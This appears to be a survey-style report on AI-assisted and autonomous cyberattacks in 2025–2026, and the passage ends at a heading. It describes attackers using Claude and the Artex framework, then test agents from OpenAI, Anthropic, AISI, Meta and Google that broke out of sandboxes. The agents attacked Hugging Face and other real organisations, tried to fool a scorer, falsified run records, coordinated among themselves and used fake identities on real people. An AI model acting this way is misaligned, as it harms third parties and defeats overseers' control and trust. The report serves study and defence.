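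People chose the targets and misled Claude about what the work was for. Claude then examined several targets at once, found weaknesses and wrote exploits. Once inside a network, it tested stolen passwords, moved between machines and sorted data by its value as intelligence. People decided when to start exploiting a weakness, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

Anthropic gives typical times for two parts of an attack:

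| Part of the attack | Agent's time | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the shortest human times go with the shortest AI times, and the longest with the longest, people account for about 3–5% of the time in these examples, less than the 10–20% of overall effort that Anthropic attributes to them. Choosing targets, setting up the system and checking results may explain the difference. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and pattern of requests to Claude but published no formula, so its figure of 80–90% for the AI's share is rough.

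The minutes are more useful for judging how far such a campaign could grow. These two approvals took 7 to 30 minutes per target, so one person could in principle handle 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day. The real number would be lower because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. So the operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

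Security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence. Reports on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can look for the same traces to find out whether they are victims too. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that other researchers doubted the attack had been 90% autonomous.

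The critics were right that outsiders couldn't check the account or use it to protect themselves. But that doesn't mean the campaign never happened, and Anthropic says it shared information with the affected organisations and notified the authorities. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in the story, since it argued in the same report that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence.

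### How the method spread

Anthropic included indicators of compromise in its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The company found that every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

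One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. It used AI throughout its operations, including to revise malware that security products had detected. Microsoft had published its own report on one of the group's methods in July, so Anthropic is not the only source on the group.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work. Even without AI, attacking a supplier can lower the cost per victim. If a skilled person's break-in costs $10,000 and exposes 200 customers, that is $50 per victim. The victims can then include small companies that would not have been worth attacking individually.

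A third group, based in China, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company. The group's agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock and reported more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Some of these may have been false, but the group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a security product.

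Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The attacks it did find therefore used weaker models than the ones that have done best in recent tests.

### Artex and the European Commission

Artex is an open-source program that lets AI models carry out hacking tasks as agents. Its developer released it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies remained available.

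According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. The FBI said the framework let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

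The FBI also linked Artex to an attack on a backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT software company. The FBI's alert of 13 November said the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but the text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins". Attempts can fail, so the attackers may have broken into fewer accounts.

The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, after the news outlet POLITICO had reported it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). An EU official told POLITICO that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the link to Artex (The Brussels Times, *European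 Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). The EU had not previously reported an attack that used an AI tool, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Martin reports that the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so its own response may have caused some of the disruption. The Commission notified the people affected but found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

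Neither the Commission nor CERT-EU has said publicly which steps the AI carried out or how closely people directed it. The case is good evidence that attackers have used AI against a major public institution, but it provides little information about how automated the attack was.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

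Binance published its own account on 3 November. The operation had begun in June, and the attackers used a tampered software download and a fake job interview to get into engineers' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' machines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by the end of the month, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

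Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in response to the theft that AI was "making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Zhao also told the Oxford Union that crypto businesses were suffering three or four hacks a day as AI helped attackers, according to Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026).

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Both men have an interest in the matter, because Zhao's explanation draws attention away from the exchange's security and Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls.

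Segal's explanation fits the known steps better, since Zhao's remarks were about hacking in general. Even if the attack didn't require AI, the thieves could have used a model to write messages or prepare the fake interview without leaving any sign on Binance's systems. On the published evidence, people led this attack, and one of the victim's AI tools helped them at one stage.

AI therefore seems to have played a small part in the largest theft in the public record. Herley's cost argument helps to explain this, because attackers with a target this valuable can easily afford skilled people. If the theft took 20 skilled people five months, at $200,000 a year each, their labour would have cost about $1.7 million, or 0.03% of what they stole.

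### More attacks through old weaknesses

Earlier in 2026, the NCSC warned that AI would find many hidden flaws and raise the risk of widespread exploitation, as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports. No such wave had appeared by September. Since then, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. According to Martin, the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available agent frameworks, combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers.

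The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the rise did not happen the way the earlier warning had suggested. Attackers seem to have needed cheap tools more than newly discovered flaws. They were using Artex from August and the rise began in September, which fits this explanation but could be a coincidence.

The NCSC's report is consistent with the cost argument but doesn't prove it. If there are 1,000 attacks every month and the share that use AI rises from 5% to 20%, AI-assisted attacks rise from 50 to 200 while the total stays the same. The NCSC didn't give a total number of attacks, which would be needed to rule this out.

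The kinds of victim don't settle the question either. The European Commission and South Korean financial institutions were worth attacking before AI agents existed. The religious institutions in the 2025 extortion campaign and the small customers that attackers can reach through a supplier are closer to the victims one would expect if the cost argument is right. But nobody has published data on whether the typical victim is getting smaller.

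McKerchar's view that ordinary security still determines who suffers a break-in has stronger support. The NCSC agrees with him about prevention and found the frameworks' activity noisy and easy to detect, though it said this might change if future frameworks were designed for stealth. That finding may also reflect which attacks investigators catch, since noisy ones are easier to find. The zero-days that the group in China found show that some attackers are already looking for weaknesses that ordinary updates can't fix.

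Easy detection is also less useful when an attack moves quickly. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex sets off alarms but works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up. The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), recommends that organisations automate the first response, so that their systems immediately cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and staff review those actions afterwards. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Its advice is consistent with McKerchar's call for a response at machine speed, but it requires more than installing updates and using strong passwords.

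The FBI describes a broad shift towards attacks that are "largely automated" rather than fully automated. No detailed account of a deliberate attack shows an agent working from the first step to the objective without a person choosing or approving anything along the way.

### Why the record is incomplete

Victims often have reasons to stay silent. The Commission waited four weeks to disclose its attack, and Regnier said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. Employees may keep quiet too. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that someone who ran a malicious file during a fake job interview can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job. He had no information that this had happened at Binance. He recommended that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who make such reports.

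Even when a victim reports an attack, it can be hard to tell whether the attacker used AI. The FBI looks for signs such as very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests, but ordinary automated tools can also be fast, and a slow agent may look like a person. Suppose AI agents carry out 10% of attacks, and investigators see these signs in 80% of those attacks and in 10% of the rest. Out of 100 attacks, they would attribute 17 to AI, but only eight of those would involve it, and they would miss two other AI attacks.

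Standard records of attacks may also leave out the most important information. Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE's catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had no category for an agent directing an attack without human intervention, which Anthropic considers a mark of the most dangerous attackers.

AI companies can see more of how attackers use AI, but only on their own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that, of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned over a year, 67.3% had used AI to make malicious software or other attack tools. These accounts belonged to people who used a monitored service and got caught, so they are not a random sample of attackers. Anthropic also says that the cases it describes in detail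 are the most notable ones, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse.

Stolen access makes the count even less reliable. When attackers use a customer's stolen key to an AI service, their activity appears under that customer's name. Anthropic found one politically motivated campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Attackers can also avoid Anthropic's monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own machines. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' Artex systems it analysed. Anthropic's reports therefore probably omit much of the activity behind the rise that the NCSC observed.

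## How OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. They got in from outside and copied private data from the company. Nobody ordered the attack, and no person chose or corrected any of the steps. It is the best-documented attack by AI agents, with published accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators.

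### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their isolation since May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces this to an agent in training whose task had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May the agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had given it an impossible task by mistake. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory, a program that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages. It failed but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it needed. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board.

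By 26 May, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and a security alert followed the next day. The staff on call traced the alert to the test and its message board, but said the test did not need to stop. The test continued until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July.

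OpenAI then fixed the known flaws and rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the crash were unaware of the message board and its significance. People inside the company had therefore seen the main warning signs six weeks before the attack, but those who decided to restart the tests did not know about them.

### Stuck agents find each other

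In the new tests, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with their cyber safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used in the way the task required. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs have this problem, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The developers included the impossible tasks by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

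Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Any given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. A few of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but the figure is strong evidence that most of the activity came from agents that were stuck.

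About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

On 8 July some agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt Artifactory. One of them, which had concluded that its task was impossible, started what became the main message board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it acts), "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

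### Fooling a check that did not exist

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They could have submitted these flags and got a perfect score. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which says that a correct flag counts only if the agent obtained it by exploiting the intended flaw. They expected a scoring program to read the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated.

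OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents attacked other companies' systems to get past the test, and OpenAI says the attacks did not improve their scores.

Hundreds of agents worked on the problem. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, falsify the records of their runs and tamper with the scoring. One agent coordinated much of this. It had the same impossible task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget, and it took over the earlier agent's notes. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator.

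Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent normally stops running before the scorer starts, so it can't learn how the scorer works. But an agent could arrange for a message to reach the others on the board after it had finished, at the risk of disrupting its own scoring. One agent volunteered for a test that might permanently crash its working environment. It never reported back, and other agents posted warnings not to repeat the test. Another agent had a large budget left and hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after other agents urged it to.

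The agents did not always coordinate well. They could post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another, but one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

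### The break-in

Hugging Face hosts large collections of data for AI research, and the agents attacked it to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers.

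Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part, and the total reached about 700. Several agents coordinated the work by assigning separate parts to the others.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's internal network and messaging system. They launched much of the attack from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

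At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably shut them down, because the agents had not mentioned running out of budget at the same time. Others carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

The tests on simulated networks don't measure whether agents can break in from outside, because the agents start with some access. In this attack, agents got into a real company from outside, using exposed credentials and zero-days they had found themselves. But they had far more resources than the agents in those tests, because hundreds of them shared their work for days. They also fell short of their objective, since they got the private data but apparently learned nothing from it that would help them fool the scorer.

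### What the agents were trying to do

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face came to the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues later found that learning how the scorer worked seemed to be the more important motive. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment:

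| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so the small difference between the first two rows does not show which motive was the main one. When the model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A better argument for their conclusion is that many of the agents already had the correct flag and were confident that their task was impossible, so a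 stolen answer would have helped them little.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their scope. One called attacking external systems "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Another paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this message as authorisation.

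At least one agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part, and OpenAI quotes others that withdrew. Agents also rejected a proposal to email a private dataset's owner from a hacked system, because they considered it social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of individual agents' runs, and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

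Some agents falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the examples were small tests that were easy to spot. The true share could be higher, since more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people. In one exception, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Hugging Face did not adopt the change.

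### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to pick out serious signs of trouble from routine security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but that the company did not know whose system it was. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement.

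Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack material. The company then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute for four and a half days (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover and averages about 25 for each of the 700 agents, so it may miss much of what they did.

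The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software. The damage was modest for attackers with administrator-level access, probably because the agents had a narrow aim. One agent could have restarted or deleted working servers but held back because of the ethical risks, a restraint Hugging Face could not have relied on.

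The main part of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which made OpenAI realise that both companies were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was twelve days after the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

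The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under US computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. One difference is that Morris meant to enter other people's computers, while nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's.

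### Commands on OpenAI's own computers

The alert that OpenAI was investigating on 20 July came from an attack on its own systems. Agents had continued to target the company's internal network after Hugging Face shut them out. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents used a published flaw to take full control of a machine that ran their test environment. They could then run commands outside their sandbox and move to connected machines.

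In a separate test on the same day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights there. That day, the agents also gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and to credentials for other internal services. They also made a network change that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

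The second model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but differed in the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour. Its agents did not have to repeat the earlier agents' work because the means of access remained available after the runs that produced it had ended. Stopping a group of agents is therefore not enough if other agents can still find what the group left behind.

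Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI says that the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, and that neither the attacks nor the break-in affected OpenAI customers' data.

### How far the outside investigation can be trusted

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the second visit they had about 285, but these turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

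The investigators tested whether the final set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the set for the agents that had sent them. They found the senders of 99. This suggests that the set includes the senders of at least about 95% of all messages, so it is unlikely to leave out a large group of agents. But many transcripts had gaps, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

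Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made those agents seem better behaved or better coordinated than they were. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

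Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the attack, and the investigators say they could not have done their work in the time they had without it. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the case as evidence that people can't count on AI to protect them from AI. But the case does show the danger of relying on a model to investigate its own conduct. The investigators had asked for faster access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they could not question the internal model that had led the attack.

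OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase many other passages. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but also disclose that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

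One critic praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so it clearly did not suppress everything embarrassing. The limited scope is a bigger problem, because the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of these.

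### Open questions

Nobody has publicly explained why so many agents stopped on 12 July, and it isn't known what they would have done with more time. On 13 July, agents regained administrator rights over Artifactory, but Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether or how the agents used them. Some agents also sent messages outside the main message board. The investigators think these were a small part of the agents' communication, but they did not have a full record of them.

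Their review ended with the events of 13 July, so it did not cover the attack on OpenAI's research computers six days later. It also left out another group of agents that found the message board after 13 July and began signing their messages as the first group had.

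## Other cases in which AI agents attacked outside systems unasked

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases and found some. Over the next two months, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real companies, and AISI reported that agents it was testing had targeted real people. In the same period, OpenAI admitted to an earlier break-in at an Australian government website. The earliest of these attacks was in January, six months before the one on Hugging Face.

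### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. The next day it identified three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth incident became known in August.

All four took place in capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber, had built for Anthropic around fictional targets. Each agent was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards, as testers usually do. Each agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

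Anthropic is most concerned about the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5. This agent planned to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. It needed an account first, and it took about 1,300 of its 1,881 actions after it decided to publish and before it succeeded. In that time it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then decided that the internet it could see was simulated.

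PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them, so the harm was smaller than the number suggests. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent, which hadn't known the company existed when it published the package, used them to get into the company's live database.

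Claude Opus 4.7 did more damage in a test where it had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the website of a real company with a nearly identical name. The agent recognised that the website was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Over the next 150 or so actions, it downloaded the email addresses of all the users, copied chat histories and deleted an account. In three other runs of the test, the agent attacked the same company. It also found accounts there that earlier intruders seemed to have created, and Anthropic suspects that those intruders were other AI agents.

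The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the agent had finished. The agent looked for it online, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and mistook nearby machines for other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's system, copied files and installed a program for controlling it remotely. Later it noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped the attack. The company may have been lucky, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from that point.

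The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its own target, realised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run. The command to end it didn't work because of another misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's software. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it explored the network and found a machine belonging to an outside party, which it took to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator rights, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

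### Months without an alarm

The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. On 27 July, Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations affected by the first group. It could reach only two at first, and neither had detected anything.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have gone online. Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The January incident was in that set, and Anthropic found it while gathering records to share with METR.

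Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it was thorough. By the method used for the cyber ranges, a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47^4). But if those transcripts contained five more incidents, even a search that weak would have only about a 4% chance of missing them all (0.53^5), so there are unlikely to be many more of the same kind. An attack that looked very different from the known ones could be harder to find, and Claude might not judge other Claude models' behaviour well.

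Most of these details come from Anthropic alone. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case. It has also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff so that METR can investigate all four cases independently.

### Fake identities in a British test

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their internet use to the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.

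AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. One recipient of the agent's code was suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

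AISI had never before seen an agent use social engineering on real people. OpenAI's agents had rejected the idea during the attack on Hugging Face, but no other agents raised such objections to the Mythos 5 agent.

Some agents did cooperate, however, which makes the comparison between models less reliable. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same task. It also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 appears to have overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to overstep, Mythos 5 would look at least that much worse about 2% of the time. But the evidence for a difference is weaker than that, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

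AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, the agents had been exceeding their limits for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. AISI found no real-world harm but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

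### Meta and Google

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had gained unintended internet access in a test run by Irregular and exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Irregular said that the cause was the same misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the other company's internal systems. Meta's statement did not mention any alterations.

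Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a capture-the-flag task from Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the task's fictional company had the same name as a real one and that Gemini was not meant to have internet access. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found online in the other two. Each time, it stopped once it realised the company was real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

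Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July, so Anthropic's review probably led to the discovery of the other cases. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. An unnamed source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should run or what safeguards they needed.

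### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent attacked an Australian government website during a task unrelated to hacking. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was doing health research when it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the incident happened in June, during internal training and evaluation, and that the company's models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

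Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws mainly on reporting by the Guardian, dates the break-in to 18 June and says that the agent needed no account or password. It also says that OpenAI's model reached four government systems in all. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at a public address that staff checked once a day.

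The agency read the email the next day but did not tell the national cybersecurity authorities until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI had waited about four weeks to report what it knew, and the agency waited another 12 days to ask about it. OpenAI has apologised and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

### How the cases compare

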